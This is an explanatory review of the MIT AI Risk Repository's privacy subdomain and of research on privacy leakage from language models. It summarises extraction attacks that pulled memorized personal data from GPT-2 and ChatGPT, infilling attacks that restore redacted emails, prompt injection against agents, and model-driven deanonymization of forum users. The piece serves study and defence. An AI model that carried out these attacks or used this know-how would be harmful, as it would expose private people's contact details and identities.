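# Privacy compromise by AI: subdomain 2.1 of the MIT AI Risk Repository

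## What the category covers and how it was made

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from artificial intelligence. They take the risks from published frameworks, which are papers and reports that list and group the ways AI could cause harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, and an expanded version followed in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. The repository has two classification schemes, one of which sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Privacy compromise is subdomain 2.1, in the second domain, "Privacy & security".

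The full label is "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". The definition covers systems that "memorize and leak sensitive personal data" and systems that infer private facts about people without their consent. According to the definition, unexpected or unauthorized sharing of information can help identity thieves or cause a company to lose confidential intellectual property. Including intellectual property makes the category wider than data protection law, which covers personal data, usually defined as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A firm's source code doesn't fit that legal definition, but the category includes it. The description names one incident, in which Samsung employees exposed this kind of company information by giving ChatGPT confidential material while coding.

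### Four ways for information to escape

The definition groups together several quite different failures. It is useful to separate them by where the information is before it gets out, because a defence that works in one place often does nothing elsewhere.

AI models can leak information from their training data. A language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, some of which contains names, addresses and medical records. Memorization is a model's retention of specific training examples, so that someone can reproduce or detect them. Extraction means recovering training examples from a model's outputs. Membership inference means only deciding whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, then knowing that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

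Three defences belong to this route. Deduplication removes repeated passages or images from the training data, on the theory that a model retains best what it meets most often. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used certain data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's records, can change what a computation outputs. Take a randomized training procedure M and two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

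Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, a result that had a 1% chance without somebody's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. With ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee by itself ensures very little protection. The protection also depends on what counts as "a single record". If one person wrote 500 of the documents, a limit on each document protects that person much less than a limit on all 500 together.

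Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as home town or income, from material that does not state it. Deduplication and unlearning do not prevent this, because the fact need not appear anywhere in the training data. Differential privacy does not help much either. It limits what a model learns from any one record, but a model that guesses someone's age from their slang is using a pattern it learned from many people's records.

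Another source of private information is what people give a system while they use it, such as pasted contracts, an inbox or a folder of files. This source has become more important with agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email, a browser or files, because an agent can send information somewhere as well as display it. Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then treats as instructions. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page for any visiting agent to forward its user's messages. Plenty of disclosures involve no attacker, and judging those requires a standard for what counts as a leak. Many researchers use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient telling a doctor about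 a diagnosis fits those norms, but a scheduling assistant sending the diagnosis to the patient's employer violates them.

Finally, the company that runs a chatbot stores the conversations, which can leak like any other stored data, even if the model works as intended. Whether such a leak is an "AI risk" is debatable, but the definition's wording about unauthorized sharing seems broad enough to include it.

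### From Weidinger's taxonomy to subdomain 2.1

Slattery and colleagues began in April 2024 by searching the Scopus database and seven preprint servers for frameworks, taxonomies and reviews of AI risk. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and ranked the remaining papers by likely relevance. The first model ranked one of four papers already known to be relevant several thousand places down, so the team switched to another model, which found it within two records. They then followed citations in both directions and asked the included papers' authors what the team had missed. This produced 43 documents and 777 risks, which the team recorded in the original wording as far as possible.

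They sorted these using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to place every item in it. They look for common themes among the items that don't fit, then add, reword or rearrange categories and sort again until every relevant item has a place. This is much quicker than building a scheme from nothing, but the team acknowledges that the starting framework still shapes how researchers see everything that comes after.

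The starting framework was *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. One of its six areas of risk, "Information Hazards", has two entries: compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information, which Weidinger's group classed as "observed", and compromising privacy or security by correctly inferring sensitive information, which they classed as "anticipated". Their earlier preprint, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), had covered the same risks in three entries: leaking private information, correctly inferring private information, and leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as business secrets. The MIT category's mixture of personal data and intellectual property probably comes from that third entry.

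The coding went in three rounds:

1. Alexander Saeri coded 100 risks against the 2022 taxonomy and discussed the results with Peter Slattery. Risks about the security and technical failure of AI systems had nowhere to go, so the two added places for them. In the same revision the leaking and inferring entries became one.
2. Saeri coded another 100 and rechecked the earlier ones. The team reworded labels that applied only to language models, and the entry became "Compromise of privacy by leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information".
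3. Saeri coded the remaining 577, all the co-authors commented, and the team wrote the short definitions.

The word "obtaining" was added to the label after the second round, but some tables in the 2026 version still omit it, including the one that counts how often the category occurs. The short definition does not explain the word. The longer description refers to systems that "collect and divulge" information, which is presumably what "obtaining" means.

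The first round merged leaking and inferring personal information into one subdomain. The published change log includes a reason for giving security its own subdomain, but none for this merger. The merger also dropped the 2022 taxonomy's labels, which marked leaking as "observed" and inference as "anticipated". Inference would no longer count as merely anticipated, since later experiments have shown that models can infer personal facts. But a single count for the subdomain doesn't show which of the two risks a given framework refers to.

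### Coding one entry

The team classified each risk by kind of harm and also gave it three codes for its cause, using a scheme developed from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy. Entity records whether the risk comes from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. Intent records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each code also has an "Other" option for descriptions that are unclear or cover several possibilities.

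If the 2022 entry on leaking sensitive information describes a model that reveals private details from its training data, the harm clearly belongs in 2.1. A coder would record the entity as AI because the model produces the output, the intent as unintentional because nobody wanted that output, and the timing as post-deployment because the leak happens while people are using the product. The timing code is slightly awkward because the model memorized the details during training, and a coder who gave weight to both stages would have to enter "Other".

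If the entry were reworded to describe an attacker who crafts prompts to extract the same details from the same model, the entity would be coded as human and the intent as intentional, and the security subdomain would be a plausible place for the entry. The team coded risks as they were presented in the 74 documents, without interpreting further. This is a reasonable way to stay faithful to the sources, but it means the codes describe how people write about privacy risks, and only indirectly how the risks work.

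### Where the category stops

The AI Risk Repository does not claim that its subdomains are mutually exclusive, but a coder had to put each risk in the single most relevant one. Several related subdomains cover risks that could also fit 2.1.

The subdomain closest to 2.1 is 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks. Its definition lists "data and privacy breaches" among the consequences of an exploited weakness. The longer descriptions also overlap. The one for 2.1 includes membership inference and prompts crafted to extract private data, and the one for 2.2 includes adversarial attacks that extract a model's data. A prompt injection that makes an agent give up its user's email could fit either subdomain. One workable rule is to ask whether the source describes the loss of privacy or the security weakness that allowed it. The causal codes suggest that the coders did something like this.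 Slattery and colleagues report that 78% of the risks in 2.2 have a human cause and 75% are intentional, compared with 26% and 13% in 2.1, so a good deal of deliberate data theft is probably classified under 2.2.

Surveillance belongs to 4.1, with disinformation and influence at scale, though it may use the same technique as inference in 2.1. A government that runs a model over millions of posts to find dissidents is inferring private facts, but this case fits 4.1 because the description of that subdomain covers mass gathering and linking of personal data, and 89% of its entries are intentional. A chatbot that works out one user's politics from a question about tax falls under 2.1. The two cases differ in purpose and scale, but there is no stated threshold for either.

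Exploited trust is harder to classify because it appears in both 2.1 and 5.1. People who treat a chatbot as a friend tell it more, and someone can design the chatbot to encourage this. The longer description of 2.1 includes AI designed to exploit users' trust so that they share private information, and credits this risk to a 2024 report on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues. The definition of 5.1, on overreliance and unsafe use, includes the same risk as trust that malicious actors exploit "to harvest information", and the description of 5.1 credits it to Weidinger's group.

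The word "correctly" sets the last boundary, between 2.1 and 3.1, false or misleading information. If a chatbot states that a named man has a criminal conviction and he has none, the error belongs to 3.1. This distinction is hard to apply because somebody who reads a model's guess about a colleague's health usually cannot tell whether it is right. A model that guesses right 70% of the time produces entries for both subdomains through the same behaviour. A confident wrong guess may also harm a person more than the exposure of a real secret would. Anyone who uses the database to look for privacy risks should search all of these neighbouring subdomains as well.

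### What the counts measure

| | 2024 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Share of risks in 2.1 | 7% | 5% |
| Share of documents that mention 2.1 | 61% | 56% |

Both shares fell as the collection grew, but the number of privacy entries rose from about 54 (7% of 777) to about 80 (5% of the larger total). In the document-by-document table of the 2026 version, 25 of the original 43 documents mention the category, as do 16 of the 31 added later. Some of the later documents have narrow subjects, such as the interaction of many AI systems, and would hardly be expected to discuss privacy. The category is still one of the most widely mentioned, behind only unfair discrimination (63% of documents) and cyberattacks and weapons (60%), and level with lack of capability or robustness.

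The coders attributed 60% of the category's risks to AI systems and 26% to humans, with the rest unclear or mixed. They coded 55% as unintentional and 13% as intentional. They placed 56% after deployment and 13% before it, and coded the other 31% as "Other". The most common combination, at 42%, is an AI system causing harm unintentionally. The next most common clearly specified combination, at 12%, is a human causing harm intentionally. Slattery and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the causes are contested in the literature, or that the subdomain is more complex than others. The spread may instead arise because the category combines several different failures with different causes.

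These figures count mentions of privacy harm and don't measure how often it happens or how bad it is. A framework can list a daily occurrence next to a remote possibility. The AI Risk Repository states that it does not capture likelihood or severity. The mentions are also not independent of one another. All three of the collection's papers from Weidinger's group count towards the 56%, including the one that supplied the starting categories.

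A single reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where it seemed relevant, and nobody has yet tested whether outside coders would classify the risks the same way. The team did check agreement when screening papers, and two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records, but deciding whether to include a paper is a different task from deciding between 2.1 and 2.2. The missing test matters because the category has unclear boundaries, and deciding a few dozen borderline cases differently would noticeably change the 5% figure.

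The choice of documents matters even more for privacy, because the team excluded frameworks that dealt with only one category of risk. That rules out every taxonomy devoted to privacy, such as the one that Lee and colleagues built from records of incidents. So the category draws on what generalists write about privacy as part of a longer list, and not on the work of the people who have thought hardest about how to divide the subject. The sourcing also contains at least one error. The longer description credits the Samsung example to two papers, but one of them, the 2021 preprint by Weidinger's group, came out about a year before ChatGPT existed.

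### What 272 experts made of it

The repository's team called for ratings of severity and likelihood, and an overlapping team has since collected some. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to the field. They chose their top concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only for risks where they claimed expertise. For privacy, 106 participants (39% of the panel) did so.

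Each of these experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts. Mean severity is the average level weighted by the points.

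Privacy, which the study calls "loss of privacy", ranked sixth or lower among the 24 risks under business as usual. Its mean score was at most 3.44, the score for false information in fifth place. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean for every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. In that scenario, the panel's average probability of catastrophe for privacy was between 5% and 10%, since no risk fell below 5% and privacy was not among the five that stayed above 10%. When the whole panel picked up to three top concerns, privacy was again outside the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it.

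A chance of at least one in twenty that privacy failures end in catastrophe within five years, with mitigations in place, is startling, so it matters how the experts' scale defined catastrophe. Its privacy column rates a breach of identifiable data as minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, substantial if it affects up to a million, and severe above that. Catastrophic means a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". That definition fits surveillance, which the taxonomy files under 4.1, far better than it fits a model reciting an address. Saeri and colleagues say they chose the taxonomy partly because its categories were mutually exclusive, but its creators say they are not.

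The middle of the scale has the opposite problem. Breaches of more than a million records are not rare, and an expert who expected even one from an AI service by 2030 could put all 100 points on "severe" or above, giving a mean of at least 4. That is higher than the panel's mean for any risk. Evidently most experts did not read the column so literally, or they doubted that AI would be to blame. They may also have been thinking of a different column, since the scale covers ten kinds of harm and "severe" physical harm includes up to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across columns.

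Experts agreed that the information sector, which includes telecommunications and data processing, is highly to extremely vulnerable to loss of privacy, and they gave health care a median vulnerability rating of 4 out of 5. Both ratings are as expected for industries that hold a lot of personal data. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, lists the ratings by sector. It also names the funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis.

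The probabilities need heavy discounting as forecasts. The participants are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate prediction, and earlier research has found that such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher odds than experienced forecasters do. Some volunteered through a public form. Each rated severity only in fields they had chosen to work in, where concern is likely to be high. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to alarm would raise the estimates for all 24 risks together. But the ranking still depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the panel named its top concerns and twentieth by severity.

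## Experiments on the leakage of training data

### Why models memorize

A language model learns by assigning higher and higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Training minimizes the loss

L = −log ∏ f(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where f is the probability that the model gives to a token after seeing the ones before it. A model that had memorized every document would have the lowest possible loss. In practice large models score almost as well on new text as on their training text, and many researchers concluded from this that they memorized very little. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that the conclusion was wrong. The two averages can be nearly equal while the model stores some individual passages word for word.

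Personal details are especially prone to leakage because a model cannot work them out from other information. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. They trained models on invented job applications to produce a "portal number" that followed from other details by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost nothing. When it was too hard, they could reduce their training loss only by tying each number to an applicant's name, and they did so. A real phone number resembles the hard case because it has no rule for a model to learn.

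*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), by a team at OpenAI, reports a related result with canaries, which are artificial training records that contain known secrets. The secret was usually a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the input displayed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without the input, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code, the model had to learn it, and later recall could become reliable.

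Repetition still matters a great deal, as do model size and prompt length. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured all three with the GPT-Neo models, whose training set is public. Each model was given the opening of a training passage and checked for whether it produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. Memorization rose by a roughly constant amount each time one of the factors grew by the same multiple. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages with 50 tokens of prompt and 65% with 450 tokens.

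These percentages are high because the sample deliberately favoured repeated passages. The estimate for the whole training set was at least 1%. In a control test with the same prompts, a GPT-2 model of similar size that had trained on different data completed 6% of the passages, against 40% for GPT-Neo, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from memory rather than guessing. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the effects of model size and repetition, and finds that models memorize structurally complex passages less often when the training data contains few copies of them.

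However, there is no fixed safe number of repetitions. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every web address of a certain type that occurred at least 33 times in one document, while the smallest reproduced none in the same test. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a code seen a few times late in training could leave a stronger trace than one seen much more often early on. Adding other canaries to the training data also made a fixed set of codes easier to detect. The effect of model size varies too. In fine-tuning, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect, provided that training stopped when performance on held-out data was best.

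### Extraction from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The 2020 attack on GPT-2 required only the ability to query the model and see the probabilities it assigned. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 text samples and looked for ones to which the model assigned unusually high probability. One of their tests compared this probability with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the same text. A string of random characters compresses badly, so if the model assigns it a high probability, the string was probably in the training data.

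"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that seemed likely to be memorized. Web searches and OpenAI's check against the training data confirmed that 604 were. Of those, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. All of this came from public web pages, but one person had posted their address and phone number as the contact for a software project, a different context from a chatbot's reply. The model also combined unrelated memorized details. One output described a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer.

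Researchers had checked candidate passages by hand, which limited how many they could confirm as training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated this check with a sorted index of the training data, counting any exact match of at least 50 tokens. Using much the same attack as before, they recovered between several hundred thousand and several million distinct passages from each of nine open models, which showed that the earlier attack had worked far better than anyone could verify by hand.

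When the team adapted the same attack to ChatGPT's chat format, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a match, a lower rate than for any other model they tested. They then found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and continue text as a model not trained for chat would. With $200 of queries, this method produced more than 10,000 distinct training passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of web text. In a check of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays. This figure applies only to the attack's outputs and does not measure how often ordinary conversations contain such data.

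Alignment, the training that turns a model into a well-behaved assistant, had hidden the memorized text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and prompted ChatGPT with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while a sister model with less chat training completed 75%. An auditor who had tested only the chat model in the usual way would have passed it. The extraction attack worked only on ChatGPT, and the team told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, describes two attacks that undo alignment.

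Later commercial models can still be made to leak training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several models in August and September 2025 that extracted copyrighted text despite the providers' safeguards. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts in some cases and eventually refused to continue, in one case after 4% of a book. These results are weak evidence about whether models leak a private person's details, which may appear only once in the training data, because famous books exist in many copies.

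### What counts as extraction

A capable model can sometimes produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, because the sentence is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave the open model OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the earlier passages. They calculated a false-positive rate of 1.84% from the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. These results support the 50-token standard that Nasr's team used and undermine studies that rely on short matches.

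Memorized text may also be too improbable for anyone to obtain. If a model produces a passage with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). An audit that takes one sample per prompt can therefore miss a passage that an attacker would get by sampling repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave passages from one novel probabilities as low as 10^−21, which was still higher than expected for a comparable novel the model had not seen. Obtaining such a passage at a thousand queries a second would take about seven times the age of the universe. By their measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da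 Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably yield only 12.3% of the book word for word.

One proposal is to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests, with a stated number of attempts. This seems right for privacy, though the number should depend on who might attack, since a stalker would give up sooner than a company that sells personal data.

### Leaks without an attack

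Most people who use a model are not trying to extract its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared prompts taken from training documents with prompts that contained no training text. The study used three open models and searched each one's full training data for matches.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
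|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the long matches produced with no prompt were software licences, code, coding exercises and other text that occurs in many copies, which makes the high figure for no prompt less alarming. Barmina and colleagues did not count personal data separately. They tested base models, which have had no chat training, and their sentences were not a sample of what real users type. The figures are therefore much better for comparing kinds of prompt than for estimating leakage from any commercial chatbot.

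Their data also show that the formula above can overestimate how often repeated sampling produces a match. When they took ten samples for each training-document prompt, between 21% and 36% of prompts produced a long match at least once. Even with the lowest single-sample rate, 9%, the formula would predict 61%. It assumes that every prompt has the same probability of producing a match, but some prompts produce one nearly every time and most never do.

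### Images, code and reconstruction

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also memorize individual training images and reproduce them. Nicholas Carlini and others showed this for Stable Diffusion in 2023. When the same team covered part of an image and had a diffusion model fill the gap, the model restored the missing part more faithfully for training images than for others.

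Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, applied this idea to diffusion models that write text, which can fill a blank using the words on both sides of it. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, then blanked out email addresses and phone numbers and asked the models to restore them. One model recovered 40.5% of the email addresses exactly. The experiment assumes the attacker has a redacted copy of the training data, which is realistic after a court release or a partial leak.

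Code can contain passwords and keys as well as names. The GPT-2 attack recovered one source file of 1,450 lines, and 35 of the 604 passages it recovered were strings such as random identifiers, which, like passwords, are impossible to guess. In ordinary use, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reportedly rarely repeated memorized code, and did so mostly when a programmer had already pasted in a long excerpt close to the original.

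Other attacks reconstruct training data without getting the model to output it verbatim. Model inversion searches for an input that the model scores as typical of some class. Against a face-recognition system, this may produce a blurred likeness of a person, which is usually less revealing than an exact copy. Gradient leakage targets federated training, in which participants such as hospitals keep their records and share only the updates to a common model computed from them. Someone who sees an update can search for records that would have produced it. Small batches make the search easier because each record accounts for more of the update. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that, even without such an attack, the shared model can expose memorized values outside the institution that holds the records.

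### Membership inference

An attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the training data can check whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Researchers often summarize such attacks by their average accuracy, but this doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to be in the data. For example, an attacker might test a million people, of whom 1,000 are in a clinic's training data. An attack that catches half of the members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else produces 500 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. Another attack catches only 1% of members but wrongly flags one outsider in 100,000. It flags about 20 people and is right about half of them. Averaged over members and outsiders, the second attack is barely more accurate than guessing, but it is much more dangerous to the people it flags. Researchers therefore judge attacks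 by the share of members they catch at a very low false-positive rate.

The harm is also uneven. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. These patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Barmina and colleagues describe the reliability of membership inference on large language models as debated, citing a 2024 evaluation by Michael Duan and others. A model may be trained on each document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, which leaves a faint signal on average. Membership is also hard to define, because a model trained on a near-copy of a news article has in effect been trained on the article, even if the exact text was absent. Comparisons can overstate an attack's success when the documents outside the training data are newer than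 those in it, because the attack may be detecting dates or topics.

Fine-tuned models are easier targets because an attacker can compare them with the original model. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites an attack that ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an attacker who can identify training data may still be unable to recover it. In experiments with planted secrets, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) found that strong membership signals often failed to identify which secrets a model would reproduce.

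### Deduplication and removing identifiers

Deduplicating training data helps reduce leakage, but the usual method is too coarse. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. The estimated number of extractable passages fell by about 5% for the smaller pair and hardly changed for the larger pair, but the deduplicated models produced memorized text slightly more often. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but some strings still occurred dozens of times within one page. Finer matching would also fail to show that a phone number in a forum post and the same number in a club newsletter belong to one person.

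Developers can also search the data for personal identifiers and delete them. Simple patterns catch a standard email address but miss one written as "sam AT gmail DOT com", and Nasr and colleagues used a language model to find more of these. Names, nicknames and descriptions are even harder to find. Segal and colleagues note that attackers can use the surrounding text to reconstruct redacted details with high accuracy. The Enron experiment shows that developers have to redact the data before training. If a company trains a model on the original records and then publishes a redacted copy, attackers can prompt the model with text from that copy to recover the redacted details.

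### Differential privacy

With δ close to zero, the (ε, δ) inequality given earlier also limits what an attacker can learn about membership:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before.

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, an attacker who starts with a 1% belief that a person's record was in the training data can raise that belief to at most about 7%. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and they can grow by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4, which gives odds of 7.4 to 99. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, a guarantee that neither deduplication nor scrubbing provides.

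If a person has two records, the exponent doubles and the belief can reach 36%; with three records, it can reach 80%. This matters for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy and released in 2025. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of training text separately, so a person discussed across many pages gets much less protection than someone whose address appears in a single sequence.

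Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on every training step (clipping) and adding random noise. Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone and with noise. They fine-tuned four small models, including VaultGemma, on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that preceded each address or number and checked whether the output contained it. Without protection, two of the models reproduced at least half of the addresses and numbers that had appeared ten times. With clipping alone, one of these models reached that level at 20 repetitions and the other at 50. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any of the addresses or numbers, however often they had appeared.

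At 50 copies the formal limit is e^250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection, so the protection was far better in practice than the guarantee required. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2022 that differential privacy is ineffective against memorization of heavily repeated data. That remains true of the guarantee, and a stronger attack than the ones Noor's team tried might show that it is also true in practice. VaultGemma never reached the 50% mark, even when it was fine-tuned without protection. Its guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuning data and so can't explain this result, and the experiment doesn't show what does.

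The noise added for differential privacy lowers a model's quality. It obscures rare facts first, because few examples support them. On student essays and clinical cases, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. They propose splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, and penalizing the first model wherever it is much more confident than the second. This brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality. Segal and colleagues also compare models, but during text generation, and report strong protection with no visible loss of quality. Both methods look promising for fine-tuning, though neither gives the unconditional guarantee of differential privacy.

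### Unlearning

People sometimes request the removal of their data after a model has been trained on it, for example under a legal right to erasure. Deleting the source is then not enough, because the model can still reproduce the data, as GPT-2 did with some pages that their owners had already taken off the web. Retraining without the data would solve the problem but is very expensive for a large model, so most unlearning methods adjust the existing model, often by training it further.

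Ordinary further training may not remove memorized data from a model. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version of it trained on another 30 billion tokens, a third of them from the original collection. The share of outputs with a long match to the original data fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. Wang and Asokan found that a later round of fine-tuning did not eliminate what their models had memorized earlier. Neither procedure was designed to erase data, and a targeted method might do much better. But ChatGPT's 3.5% is a reason to test any such method with several kinds of attack before concluding that the data is gone.

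### From extraction rates to harm

Nearly all of these experiments give the attacker some advantage. Noor's team supplied the exact words before each secret, and Wang and Asokan supplied the words on both sides of it. Such choices are reasonable for testing whether a leak is possible, or whether one model or defence is safer than another. To estimate how many people are harmed, researchers would also need to know how often anyone attempts extraction, whether the output can be tied to a real person, and whether the same facts could be found with a web search, as they could for the 16 private individuals whose contact details GPT-2 produced.

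## Experiments on inference and on assistants that handle private information

A model can reveal private facts about people without having memorized anything about them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of attribute inference by language models, gives the example of an online comment complaining about an intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Weidinger's group had classed the risk as only "anticipated" a year earlier.

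### Inferring attributes

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and a correct answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). The team estimated that the models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human investigators would need.

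The researchers also used inference to make the answer key. They read each profile, searched the web for harder clues, and kept only the labels they felt at least "quite certain" about, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160. So the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about the quarter of attributes they could work out. It doesn't mean that a stranger could learn most Reddit users' incomes. GPT-4's near-human accuracy is still impressive, because the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and GPT-4 could not.

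### Identifying pseudonymous authors

A few inferred attributes may be enough to single out one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on accounts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. It reported precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall, the share of findable people the attacker correctly identifies.

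Guesses about who owns a truly anonymous account can't be checked, so the team built tests with known answers. Some Hacker News users link to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers had a model strip the links, names and other direct identifiers from those accounts. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tested whether an attack could match the halves.

Their method has four steps. A model summarizes each account as a list of personal details. Software converts the summaries into vectors and finds the closest candidates. A stronger model compares the candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the method uses a confidence score to decide which matches to keep. The older method in the table adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

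| Task | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' comments across a one-year gap | about 33% | about 0% |

The film result is low because most users had mentioned only a few of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. In a separate test, the team gave an agent web search and 338 Hacker News profiles stripped of identifying details. The agent correctly named 67% of the people, at 90% precision and a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

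The 99% precision in the table assumes that everyone the attacker looks for has an account in the pool. If only a share π of them do, then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F),

where T is the chance of picking the right account for someone who has one, W is the chance of picking a wrong one, and F is the chance of picking any account for someone who has none. Take T = 45%, W = 0.5% and F = 1%. Precision is 99% if everyone has an account, but 31% if one person in a hundred does. An attacker can compensate by keeping only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that this would still find about 9% of findable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match, though they warn that estimates for such rare matches vary a lot.

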